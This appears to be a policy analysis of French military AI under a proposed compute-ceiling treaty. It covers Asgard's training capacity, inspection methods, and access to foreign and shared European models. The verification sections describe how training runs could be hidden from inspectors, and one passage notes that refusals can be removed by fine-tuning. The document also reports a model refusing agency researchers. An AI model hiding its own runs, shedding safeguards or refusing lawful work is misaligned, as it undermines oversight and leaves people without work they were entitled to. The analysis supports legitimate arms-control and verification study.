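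French officials are worried about cybersecurity. KultureGeek's *La France renforce son accord avec Mistral pour l'IA dans les ministères*, citing the newspaper Les Échos, reports that in September 2026 the state signed a new civilian agreement with Mistral, worth €6 million over 2026 and 2027, and made cybersecurity its first priority. Over the summer, hackers had stolen tax data on 678,000 people and professionals.

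Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October with cyberdefence as a main selling point. Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight* (in French) reported the company's argument that companies and governments "should not have to depend" on the supplier of a closed model who could switch off their defences at will. Mistral says the model is among the best open-weight models for cyberdefence but still has to improve in several areas. So the model France can be sure of keeping is, by general measures, some way behind those an attacker might use.

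The armed forces' use of AI in this field is mostly secret. Rondepierre told the deputies that AMIAD supplies tools to the cyberdefence command, some in operational use since 2024. The tools detect influence campaigns that use fake images, videos and recordings, and help prepare a response. This is also a contest, because detectors have to keep up with forgers. He added that some actions in cyberspace were already particularly dangerous, and that AMIAD did not develop such technologies but had to think about how to face them.

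A defender has some advantages that help make up for a weaker model. The ministry can search its own code before anyone else sees it, run a cheaper model over it a hundred times, and disconnect its most sensitive machines. But it has to close every serious hole, while an attacker needs to find only one. These advantages are unlikely to make up for a model several years behind the attacker's.

Intelligence analysis is a mixed case. A senior French officer told AFP that forces on the Ukrainian front intercept ten million pieces of data a minute. Having a frontier model read them all would be too expensive for any army, so small models have to sort them before a stronger one studies the few that look important. The quality of the best model matters for those few, for instance when scattered messages together suggest that a unit is about to move. For the rest, having enough chips and clean data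 probably matters more. Much of the useful material is also specialised. Rondepierre mentioned work with Mistral on satellite images and hyperspectral images, which record many more colours than the eye can see. General models have little training on such material.

Agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps and use other software to do it. Mensch called Mistral's agent platform "very useful in a military headquarters" and in coordinating tactics on the battlefield. Small differences in model quality matter a lot over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody corrects it, it will complete a hundred-step plan without error about 37% of the time. At 95% per step it will almost never succeed, and at 99.9% it will succeed about 90% of the time.

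The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that no one catches them, whereas a staff officer would check the plan at several points. But frequent checks reduce the speed that makes agents attractive. If an opponent's headquarters could trust its agents with a whole plan and a French one could not, French commanders would decide more slowly than their opponents. Rondepierre described shortening the cycle of observing, deciding and acting as a central purpose of military AI, so the ministry would take such a gap seriously.

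### What a ceiling would cost, with and without rivals

Mistral Large 4, which Mistral trained for two months, very probably exceeds the ceiling in MIRI's proposed treaty, since DeepSeek-V3 exceeds it with about two-thirds as many parameters. Under that treaty, it could become the last large French base model. Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA, donnant aux sociétés plus de contrôle* (2026) reported its release on 29 October. Anyone can now store a copy, so French forces could keep it, but so could Russian forces. A published model gives France no advantage over Russia. Any advantage would have to come from private fine-tuning, better data and more chips, which a ceiling on new base models would mostly leave unrestricted.

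If the treaty bound every serious rival, the French forces would lose little in most of the uses in the table. Guns, sights and drones would go on improving. The assistant and the document tools would stay about as good as they are. In cyber operations France would remain behind the United States and China, but the gap would stop growing, which a French cyber commander might prefer to having no treaty.

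If Russia or another capable opponent stayed outside the agreement and could obtain enough chips, French cyber operations would suffer most, and the harm would grow with each model the opponent trained. Planning with agents would probably be the next most affected, and embedded systems the least. A single secret training run would have a similar effect, because a model that finds flaws nobody else can find is useful immediately and its owner can hide where it came from. The armed forces would therefore have a strong reason to insist on good verification, even if they accepted the ceiling.

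The other terms of a treaty could matter more to AMIAD than the ceiling. The methods that shrink a model to fit on a drone also let a data centre do more with the same chips. A treaty that restricted research into more efficient algorithms, as the MIRI draft does to keep its ceiling effective, might therefore hold back embedded AI that the ceiling itself would not restrict. The senators would object, because they want France to place no limits on its research into autonomous weapons while it regulates how its forces use them. They also think, however, that the main danger for France lies more in its doctrine, organisation and equipment than in a technological lag.

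The ministry's legal position is also weakest on cyber, because its June 2026 definition of defence AI probably leaves out the defence of networks. If so, a treaty clause copied from it would protect the guns and drones that don't need frontier models, but not network defence, which most plausibly does.

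## What the classified supercomputer could train, and whether it could be inspected

For most French military AI, the defence ministry takes a model published by another organisation and adapts it with its own data. Much of that data is secret, and the ministry bought the Asgard supercomputer to process it. The name stands for *Architecture souveraine de génération d'intelligence artificielle pour la recherche et la défense*, according to the Assemblée nationale record of Rondepierre's hearing. Asgard is probably far too small to train a frontier model. But it could exceed a limit as low as the MIRI draft's in about a month, and other governments would have trouble noticing from outside.

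### How the ministry got Asgard

Lecornu announced the project in June 2024 at Eurosatory, an arms fair near Paris, but declined to give the machine's capacity, according to C4ISRNET. He said French defence firms could run their AI on it in a protected environment, and the higher education ministry and other departments would also get computing time. He compared this to the atomic energy commission sharing its capacity with civilians in the 1960s.

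On 24 October 2024 the ministry announced that it had given Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the French telecoms company Orange the contract for what it said would be Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer dedicated to AI (Ministère des Armées, 2024). They would deliver it in autumn 2025 to Mont-Valérien, a fort in Suresnes, just west of Paris, and it would be fully operational by the end of that year. It would have no connection to the internet. Although HPE is American, only French citizens with a defence secrecy clearance would maintain the machine.

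The ministry inaugurated Asgard on 4 September 2025, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer*. It may not have been complete by the end of the year. ANOCR's *Audition de la MINARM* (2025), a retired officers' association's summary of a parliamentary hearing with the minister, still lists the supercomputer's deployment under the 2026 budget for AI, which is €400 million, a third more than in 2025. This is weak evidence of a delay, though, because budgets often cover machines that are already running.

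The ministry does not appear to have announced an expansion since. Rondepierre warned the deputies that the machine would be obsolete within a few years, so the ministry will have to replace it fairly soon. The 2024 press release also promised an industrial plan for later AI supercomputers, led by the DGA. The DGSE (France's foreign intelligence service) and the atomic energy commission's weapons division were to take part. Asgard's size is therefore a poor guide to how much classified computing France will have in 2030.

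### Why the data cannot go elsewhere

Before Asgard, the ministry had no machine that was both powerful enough for this work and cleared for secret data, as Rondepierre explained in his interview with the Ministère des Armées. He described the new capacity as "secret" level, the lower of the two classification levels in French law since 2021. If that is still the limit, the ministry would have to run its most sensitive work, such as AI for nuclear deterrence, on another machine.

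The secret material is often raw recordings. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* mentions radar signals, electronic warfare captures, video and underwater sound. A recording of a foreign submarine shows what French sonar can hear, and perhaps where it was listening. On a commercial cloud, the provider's staff or a court in the provider's home country might be able to access it. Engineers can't easily clean the recordings first, because they want models that still work in fog, rough seas and jamming.

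A trained model can also retain traces of its training data, so the ministry would have to treat a model trained on secret recordings as secret. A foreign inspector who copied the model might learn something about the recordings without opening them.

Rondepierre wants to combine more of this data. He told the deputies that the ministry keeps intelligence, tactical data and logistics records in separate systems with different classifications, following rules devised for paper documents in safes. If he succeeds, a machine like Asgard will bring together information that the ministry has kept apart. That should improve its models, but it would also make the site more attractive to spies and the ministry more wary of visitors.

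### An estimate of what Asgard could train

The computation used in a training run is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

The ministry has not published how many chips Asgard has, or of what type. The estimates below assume 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. They also assume 40% utilisation, meaning that training achieves 40% of the chips' advertised speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Asgard would then perform 4×10^17 operations per second, or about 3.5×10^22 per day.

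Two pieces of evidence suggest that 1,000 chips is the right order of magnitude. One is the size of Jean Zay, the main civilian machine for AI research in France. GENCI, the public body that buys supercomputers for French researchers, added 1,456 H100 chips to it in an extension that opened in May 2025, according to its *2025 année charnière*. The other is Rondepierre's remark that retraining one large language model would take the ministry's whole computer. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take a month on 1,000 chips, which fits his remark. On 10,000 chips it would take three days, which he would hardly have presented as a constraint. But he was speaking in January 2025, before HPE had delivered Asgard, and may have meant an older machine.

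The table also shows the results for 5,000 chips, in case Asgard is much bigger than assumed. Two thousand chips of Nvidia's next generation would be about as fast as 5,000 H100s.

| Training run | FLOP | With 1,000 chips | With 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a robot model such as OpenVLA | 2×10^22 at most | 14 hours | 3 hours |
| Most the MIRI draft allows for fine-tuning | 10^23 | 3 days | 14 hours |
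| MIRI draft's ceiling | 10^24 | 1 month | 6 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3×10^24 | 3 months | 17 days |
| EU AI Act's threshold | 10^25 | 10 months | 2 months |
| Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate | 5×10^26 | 40 years | 8 years |

Even if Asgard were five times as large as assumed, its chips would be obsolete before it could finish training a frontier model such as Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

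Asgard is well suited to the work AMIAD describes. It could fine-tune a vision-language-action model overnight, or train many small models at once on new recordings of drones. A three-month run on the whole machine would be enough to train a general model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, but the forces, defence firms and other ministries would have to wait. Rondepierre said more machines let engineers try things faster, and they would lose that speed during the run. The ministry has little reason to do this while Mistral trains bigger models at its own expense.

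### How Asgard could break a strict ceiling

Training a new base model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be the obvious way to breach the MIRI draft. Fine-tuning an existing model for too long is a more likely breach, because the draft's limit for that is 10^23 FLOP, which Asgard could reach in three days.

Adapting a model to the ministry's documents would stay far below this limit. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, where a token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3×10^24 operations, in line with the figure in the table. With 10^23 FLOP, the same model could be trained on another 450 billion tokens, or more than three million books. The ministry probably doesn't have that much useful text.

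Learning by trial and error has no such natural limit, because the model produces its own practice material. A program can practise air combat in a simulator, and a language model can practise breaking into simulated networks, for as long as the computer is available. Developers have put more and more computation into this sort of training since 2024, and it is probably what French cyber forces would want most if their opponents had better models. A French engineer could plausibly exceed the limit this way without anyone in the ministry deciding to build a forbidden model.

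### Why other governments would care

Asgard could matter to American and Chinese negotiators despite its size, because a small machine becomes more useful as algorithms improve. xAI says it trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 chips, two hundred times the number assumed here for Asgard. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a three-month run on Asgard in 2028 would achieve as much as one nine times as large in 2026. That is equivalent to almost 3×10^25 FLOP with today's methods, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

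Asgard can also start from a copy of any open-weight model, including one that would exceed the ceiling if somebody trained it after the treaty took effect. Most of the computation was done before the model was published, and a few days of further training on secret data might add a capability that nobody outside knows about.

Other governments also don't know how big Asgard is. A treaty works partly by letting each party stop preparing for the worst, but Russian or Chinese planners who can't count Asgard's chips have to allow for many more than 1,000. The argument that Asgard is too small to matter won't persuade them unless they can check its size.

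Nor is it the only secret French computer. The table below compares it with machines that the atomic energy commission runs for defence, as CEA's *CCMD* and Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program* describe them:

| Machine | Main use | Published size | Could it train large models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgard | Military AI | None | Yes, up to about 10^25 FLOP |
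| EXA1 HE | Simulation for the nuclear weapons division | 477 nodes with Nvidia Grace Hopper chips | Yes, probably faster than Asgard |
| CCMD | Classified computing for defence partners | 768 ordinary processors | No |

EXA1 HE has about 1,900 chips, four in each node, and each chip is at least as fast as an H100. On the same assumptions as for Asgard, the machine could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. The ministry's claim that Asgard is Europe's largest covers only classified machines dedicated to AI, so it can be true even if a weapons laboratory has more AI chips.

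The DGSE has supercomputers too. The deputy Isabelle Rauch (2025) wrote in her opinion on the 2026 defence budget that the service had a significant lead over other European countries in supercomputers and codebreaking, but she did not say how many chips it has or of what kind. An agreement that covered only Asgard would therefore miss at least one machine that may be more powerful, and perhaps several. Engineers could also train a model partly on one machine, carry it to another on a disk and continue there, so inspectors would have to add up the computation across sites.

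### What inspectors could check without reading the data

How much inspectors need to see depends on the ceiling. Over five years of continuous use, 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation would perform about 6×10^25 operations. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could count Asgard's chips once, check occasionally that none had been added, and ignore what the machine was doing. At 10^25, they would need to know whether one project had taken up most of the machine for ten months. At 10^24, they would have to recognise one month-long run among many legitimate ones.

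The MIRI draft is much stricter than this, requiring foreign inspectors to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP. On the assumptions above, Asgard reaches that threshold in seven hours. Its users could start three such runs in a day, so American and Chinese officials would in effect have to be stationed permanently at Mont-Valérien.

**Counting chips** reveals the least secret information. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, is a good precedent. Its inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design. Inspectors at Asgard could likewise count the chips in covered racks, compare the total with HPE's delivery records, seal the racks and return later to check the seals. The main weakness is that a count only covers declared chips. A government that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to do so on a machine it had publicly inaugurated,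 so inspectors would also need to trace chips from the factory and look for undeclared sites.

Measuring power use is a useful second check. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 chips need about 1.3 megawatts, plus cooling. A meter on the supply to the computer hall would show roughly how many chips were working and for how long, but not what they were doing. A long training run usually draws power steadily, but so might a queue of short jobs, and an operator could run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern.

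**Records of workloads** come closest to showing whether a training run had broken the ceiling. A supercomputer's scheduling software already records when each job starts and how many chips it uses. Even with the names removed, these records would show any job large enough to break the ceiling. Army Recognition reports that everything in Asgard is instrumented for audit, though presumably for French security officers. But French staff run the software and could edit the records. To make that harder, the ministry could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each day's records, which would reveal nothing about their content but would no longer match if someone changed them later. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the records were accurate to begin with. A user could also hide a long run by splitting it into short jobs with different names.

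Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking training records by saving copies of a model at intervals during training, so that an inspector could rerun a sample of the steps and see whether the results matched the declared run. At Asgard, the rerun would need the secret training data, so it would have to be done on a machine inside the fort that reported only whether the results matched.

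In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. They think that states could eventually verify compliance while keeping secrets, but that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat. They had in mind projects that use thousands of high-end chips, so a site of Asgard's size would be near or below the bottom of their range.

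Any device that monitors secret activity and reports to foreigners needs a safeguard against revealing too much. Britain and Norway worked on the same problem for nuclear warheads, and built a detector that measured an object's radiation but showed only a green or red light. The host worried that the detector might leak secrets, and the inspectors worried that the host might have rigged it. So the two sides designed it jointly and chose at random which copies to use and which to take apart. Something similar could work for an AI cluster, although a computer hall is far more complicated than a radiation detector and engineers change its software constantly.

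A cruder method would be to require the ministry to divide Asgard into blocks of 64 chips without fast connections between them, and have inspectors check the cables by eye. One block would need about fifteen months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but could still do most ordinary fine-tuning. However, France would lose the ability to retrain a large model on the whole machine, which is the fallback Rondepierre wants if suppliers cut the country off.

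### What France would be likely to refuse

France has not said what it would let inspectors do at Asgard, since no one is known to have asked. The ministry's conditions for its own suppliers are the best guide. If HPE's American engineers may not maintain the machine, American or Chinese officials are very unlikely to be allowed to watch it run. The ministry would also almost certainly refuse to let foreigners read its code, data or trained models. But for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft would require the ministry to report its training code beforehand, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and hand over saved copies of the model on request, including the finished one.

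France would probably refuse any device that could stop the supercomputer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip together with a secure processor that could block operations that break an agreed rule, so inspectors would not need to see the data. But French officials would have to accept that hardware under somebody else's rules might switch off a military computer during a war, and France's policy of strategic autonomy is largely meant to prevent that.

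France has more room to negotiate over the chip count. Lecornu refused to disclose Asgard's capacity, but the atomic energy commission publishes the exact number of processors in a classified centre and the number of nodes in a machine that simulates warheads. HPE also knows how many chips it delivered, so the number may not be much of a secret from Washington. France could give the count to an international body in confidence and lose very little.

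Power readings and anonymous job records fall somewhere in between. Neither reveals the data on the machine, but a sudden rise in use could show that the forces were preparing an operation. The ministry could reduce that risk by releasing the figures months late. They would still expose a run that had broken the ceiling, but not in time to stop it. The records would also show how defence firms use Asgard, and those firms compete with American ones. French negotiators might accept monthly totals but resist anything more detailed.

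France's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it might let inspectors examine Asgard's chips when it retires the machine, but not while the armed forces are using it. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy invited foreign experts to see the plants at Pierrelatte and Marcoule, where France had made material for its bombs, after it had shut them down and begun to dismantle them. France has never accepted foreign inspections of its working warheads.

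France's answer would also depend on who the inspectors were and what it got in return. A French government that turned away American inspectors might admit a small team from an international agency, especially if the agency had the same access to classified sites in the United States and China. Even then, EXA1 HE and the DGSE's computers would be harder to open to inspectors than Asgard. The ministry could present inspection of Asgard as a condition for having France's rivals inspected, but it would be much harder to explain why foreigners were counting chips in the laboratory that maintains the nuclear deterrent.

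## Whether foreign or shared European models could take the place of national ones

Accepting limits on frontier AI would harm French forces much less if they could count on getting advanced models from elsewhere, regardless of the effect on Mistral. They could buy American commercial models, rely on access guaranteed by treaty, or share a model with other European states.

### What France already gets from the United States

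Besides buying Nvidia's processors, the ministry chose HPE and Orange over Atos, a French computer maker, for the Asgard contract. According to the Assemblée nationale record, a deputy asked Lecornu during the autumn 2024 budget hearings whether choosing a mostly American bid would harm French sovereignty, when the state was trying to buy Atos's strategic assets. The ministry still signed the contract with HPE and Orange.

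French intelligence has depended on American software too. The DGSI, the domestic intelligence service, adopted Palantir's data-analysis tools after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and renewed the contract in December 2025. Lecornu announced in 2026 that ChapsVision would replace Palantir, which the service had used for about ten years. EGE's *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, from a Paris school that teaches economic intelligence, lists the big cloud providers and proprietary software among the dependencies that hold back French military AI. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* (2026) treats American technology as a central question for the forces' freedom of action. It is not clear how much military work runs on American clouds.

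Official policy allows for some dependence. In June 2026 the Ministère des Armées said that it must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and must "control the dependencies to which it consents". Vincent Strubel, who runs the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told deputies in May that digital autarky was a counterproductive illusion (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026)). He also admitted that France does not always know what its digital systems consist of, which makes it hard to control a dependence or consent to one. In 2018 the United States blocked a French sale of Scalp cruise missiles to Egypt because the missile contained an American component, a veto France had hardly agreed to when it accepted the component.

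How much a dependence matters depends on what happens when it ends:

| American supply | If Washington or the supplier cut it off |
|---|---|
| Processors | Machines already in France keep running, but France can't easily replace them |
| HPE's work on Asgard | The computer runs under French maintenance, with spare parts harder to get |
| Software on French servers | It runs for a while without updates or support |
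| A model whose weights (its trained parameters) France holds | It keeps running, but newer versions stop |
| A model on the supplier's servers | It stops at once |

### Access to the best models in 2026

American companies normally sell their best models in the form described in the last row. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, to about forty organisations, almost all of them American, according to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *AI and Cybersecurity*. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access and confirmed a significant improvement. Campus Cyber (2026), a French cybersecurity hub, could only call the improvement probable until independent Europeans had checked it.

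By the start of June, Anthropic had agreed in principle to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos. But Clubic's *Claude Mythos arrive à l'ENISA, mais l'Europe veut garder ses données* reported that Anthropic had insisted on US government approval before giving any foreign government access, and that Washington had already rejected several attempts to expand access.

On 12 June the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards that Anthropic sold to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's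 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, the order also barred citizens of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, close allies that share more intelligence with Washington than France does.

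Washington lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to cooperate on security protocols for these models and future ones. The commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing it. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that a small group of American cybersecurity firms had gained access to Mythos 5 the week before, and that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

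ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September and already had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos, le modèle d'IA le plus puissant* (2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe obtient enfin l'accès à Mythos, le puissant modèle IA d'Anthropic* noted that ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. No French agency appears to have announced its own access.

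For most purposes this record is tolerable. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models worked throughout. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026) reported that OpenAI had opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted European defenders in May. A ministry that wanted a good assistant or translator could rely on American suppliers, especially if it kept two. But a customer that wanted the best cyber model, as French cyber forces would, waited months for a version that Anthropic had already replaced and that Washington could withdraw in an evening.

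Even with perfect access to a foreign model, France would risk giving the supplier a list of the vulnerabilities the model finds in French code. Mensch told the National Assembly in May, "You can't have the French military's source code scanned by Mythos", because it would create an "irreparable dependency" (The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026)). He had a commercial reason to say so, since Mistral was building a rival product, but the EU had the same worry. Clubic reported that Brussels and Anthropic had yet to settle how much of European systems the company would see. Patricia Lemoine, a deputy from Macron's party, asked the government in June what red lines it set on the material anyone could submit to the model (Lemoine, in *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*). The government does not seem to have published any.

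### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense doesn't face export controls on American models, but it still had a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use. Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to WKNO's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

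The Pentagon had used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, winning one case and losing the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished the company for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models running in national security systems (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly and requires no hostile intent (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), but in mid-November the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of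 its contracts.

The appeals court's reasoning matters more to France than the result. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) gives the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation and cost lives.

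On this reasoning, an army can run a model on its own machines and still depend on whoever trained it. France would have less leverage than the Pentagon, which is a bigger customer and found another supplier the same day. France could also switch between American companies, but all of them are subject to the US government, which issued the June order.

### What a guarantee would have to contain

A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by obliging the states with the leading developers to supply the others. Such a guarantee would matter if a few supervised laboratories kept working above the treaty's ceiling while other countries promised not to. France would then be giving up something that others kept, and it would want access to their models in return. If all parties stopped at the same ceiling, nobody would have a better model to supply.

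No French official has set out terms, but the ministry's contracts and doctrine suggest four conditions.

France would need at least to keep the weights of a foreign or shared European model on its own soil, because the ministry will not send secret data to a foreign server. The Asgard machine could probably run such a model. One ten times the size of Mistral Large 4 would take up about ten terabytes, which is the memory of 125 H100 chips, or an eighth of the number Asgard is assumed to have.

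The supplier would have **no remote shut-off** if the computer stayed offline and the software contained no licence check. If Judge Lin is right about backdoors, American classified systems already meet this condition and the first. Both are therefore technically possible for a customer that the supplier's government trusts.

**Updates** are harder to guarantee, since nobody can stockpile future models. A supplier could deliver each version six months late and blame technical difficulties. The delay would matter a great deal for network defence, though little for translation. A treaty might require the supplier to deliver each new version on the day its own armed forces received it. Or the supplier could deposit each version with an international body, which would release it if the supplier defaulted, as software companies sometimes do for business customers. That body would need very strong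 security, because it would hold a collection of the world's most dangerous models.

Giving France free military use of a foreign or shared model would conflict with the purpose of limiting frontier AI. Governments would impose limits because they fear that the most capable models could break into infrastructure, help design weapons or escape human control. The danger falls if few copies exist and outsiders can monitor their use. France would be asking for a copy on a classified machine, for purposes it would not disclose, with the right to retrain it. Engineers who have a model's weights can remove its trained refusals with a modest amount of fine-tuning. Other signatories would ask for the same terms, and a dozen general staffs would end up with dangerous models under a treaty meant to confine such models to a few supervised places.

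The international nuclear system avoids this problem by excluding military use. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails, so that they do not need to enrich their own. The uranium is for power reactors, and countries that draw on it must accept inspections. A similar arrangement might give France an AI model for hospitals and offices, and perhaps for network defence under monitoring, but it would give the armed forces little they could not already get.

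The disagreement may be narrower in practice than in principle. French ministers have said since 2019 that France will not field fully autonomous lethal weapons, one of the two uses Anthropic denied the Pentagon. France could probably accept that restriction in a treaty, where it would have a say in how the terms were defined. Offensive cyber operations would be much harder to give up. The armed forces ministry has had a public doctrine for them since 2019, and they are probably the use other parties would most want to exclude.

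France has turned down guaranteed access before. In December 1962 President Kennedy offered de Gaulle Polaris missiles on terms like those he had just agreed with Britain, which would assign its missiles to NATO but could use them alone if its supreme national interests were at stake. De Gaulle refused the next month. British submarines still carry American missiles. France did buy a dozen American tanker aircraft in the 1960s to refuel its nuclear bombers, and French crews flew them. French governments seem to mind American equipment less than American conditions on its use, which suggests that a model France held outright would be easier to accept than any promise of access.

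### Whether Germany would share control

When Washington cut off access in June, France and Germany responded by calling for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris (Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026)). Both are founders of EFAI, the planned European laboratory, but neither government has said publicly who would decide on the military use of a common model.

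A shared European model would avoid the usual objection to shared military equipment, which is that a partner can withhold it. During the Libyan war of 2011, in which France played a leading part, Germany pulled its crew members out of NATO's radar aircraft over the Mediterranean. A model needs no joint crew. Once the partners had trained it, each could run a copy on its own classified machine without telling the others, and Germany could not recall the French copy.

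The partners would instead exercise control during training. They would have to agree on the data, the target capabilities, what the model should refuse to do, and when to start training the next model. A German government might decline to pay for training on targeting data, or insist on refusals that French engineers would then have to remove. Germany would be in a strong position to insist, since its 2026 defence budget is nearly twice France's.

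France and Germany also authorise military force differently. A French president can order an operation and inform parliament within three days, whereas the Bundestag must approve armed deployments. If each military use of a shared model needed joint approval, French forces would have to wait for a German vote, and no French government would agree to that.

Germany might not want joint approval either, because it would become partly responsible for every French operation that used the model. Letting each partner answer for its own copy would be politically easier for Berlin. The closest precedent is in arms exports. After the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in 2018, Germany stopped arms sales to Saudi Arabia and held up weapons that other Europeans had built with German parts. The following year France and Germany agreed that neither would normally block the other's exports if its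 own parts made up less than a fifth of their value. A partner with a larger share can still object, and Germany's share of a common model might well be larger than a fifth.

European institutions are not an obvious place to develop a military model. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, generally requires projects to focus exclusively on civil applications, and dozens of German universities have adopted rules against military research. A shared civilian base model that each country's armed forces train further on their own secret data is more likely. This would suit AMIAD, which already works this way with Mistral's models.

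A common model would also spread any weakness it had. Strubel warned the deputies that deploying the same AI models everywhere could create a monoculture, in which flaws surface later in many systems at once. If French, German and Polish forces all built on one base model, an enemy who found a way to deceive it could use the same method against all of them. Keeping Mistral's models as an alternative would reduce the danger, but a treaty that stopped Mistral from training would slowly remove that alternative.

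### What French doctrine could accept

Strubel told the deputies that France should strengthen Europe's collective capacity while keeping sovereign prerogatives at national level. He was talking about cybersecurity, but the principle also fits a model that Europeans train together and each state uses alone. France has treated its nuclear force in a similar way, offering to discuss the force's European role with allies while reserving any decision to use it for the president. Of the three substitutes, a shared European model would be the easiest to reconcile with French doctrine, provided every partner held a full copy and needed nobody's permission to use it.

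A shared European effort would also save money. At about €2 an hour, a rough market price for renting an H100, the 100 million processor hours a year under discussion for EFAI would cost around €200 million, half of the ministry's AI budget for 2026. If the seven founding states split the bill equally, each would pay less than €30 million.

The main drawback would be that France could no longer decide alone when to train a new model or what to put into it, and that its partners would have the same base model as its own forces. Rondepierre's fallback in case of losing a supplier would be European rather than French. The forces would probably still want a purely French model for anything that touches nuclear deterrence, though a small one might be enough.

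The ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty would also apply to a shared European model, however many states trained it. A treaty with a higher ceiling, or one that allowed a few supervised projects above the ceiling, could leave room for one European project. France would then be limiting its own development in exchange for a share in a model at or near the frontier, which is a much better offer than a freeze.

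American commercial models could supplement this for unclassified work and for testing French defences against the best available attacker. They cost little, but they would barely reduce French objections to a ceiling, because Washington showed in June how quickly it could cut off access. A treaty guarantee of access might be useful insurance alongside a European model, particularly for network defence, where France could accept limits on use more easily. France would be unlikely to accept such a guarantee in place of the right to train, unless the weights were already in the country and the restrictions matched what French policy already forbids.

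The shared model could replace a French one only if Germany and the other partners stayed in the project for as long as the treaty lasted. France would need to agree with Germany on who could use the model, and for what, before signing, because it would then give up the option of building its own model and, with it, most of its bargaining power.

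## Whether a defence exemption would leave the limits working

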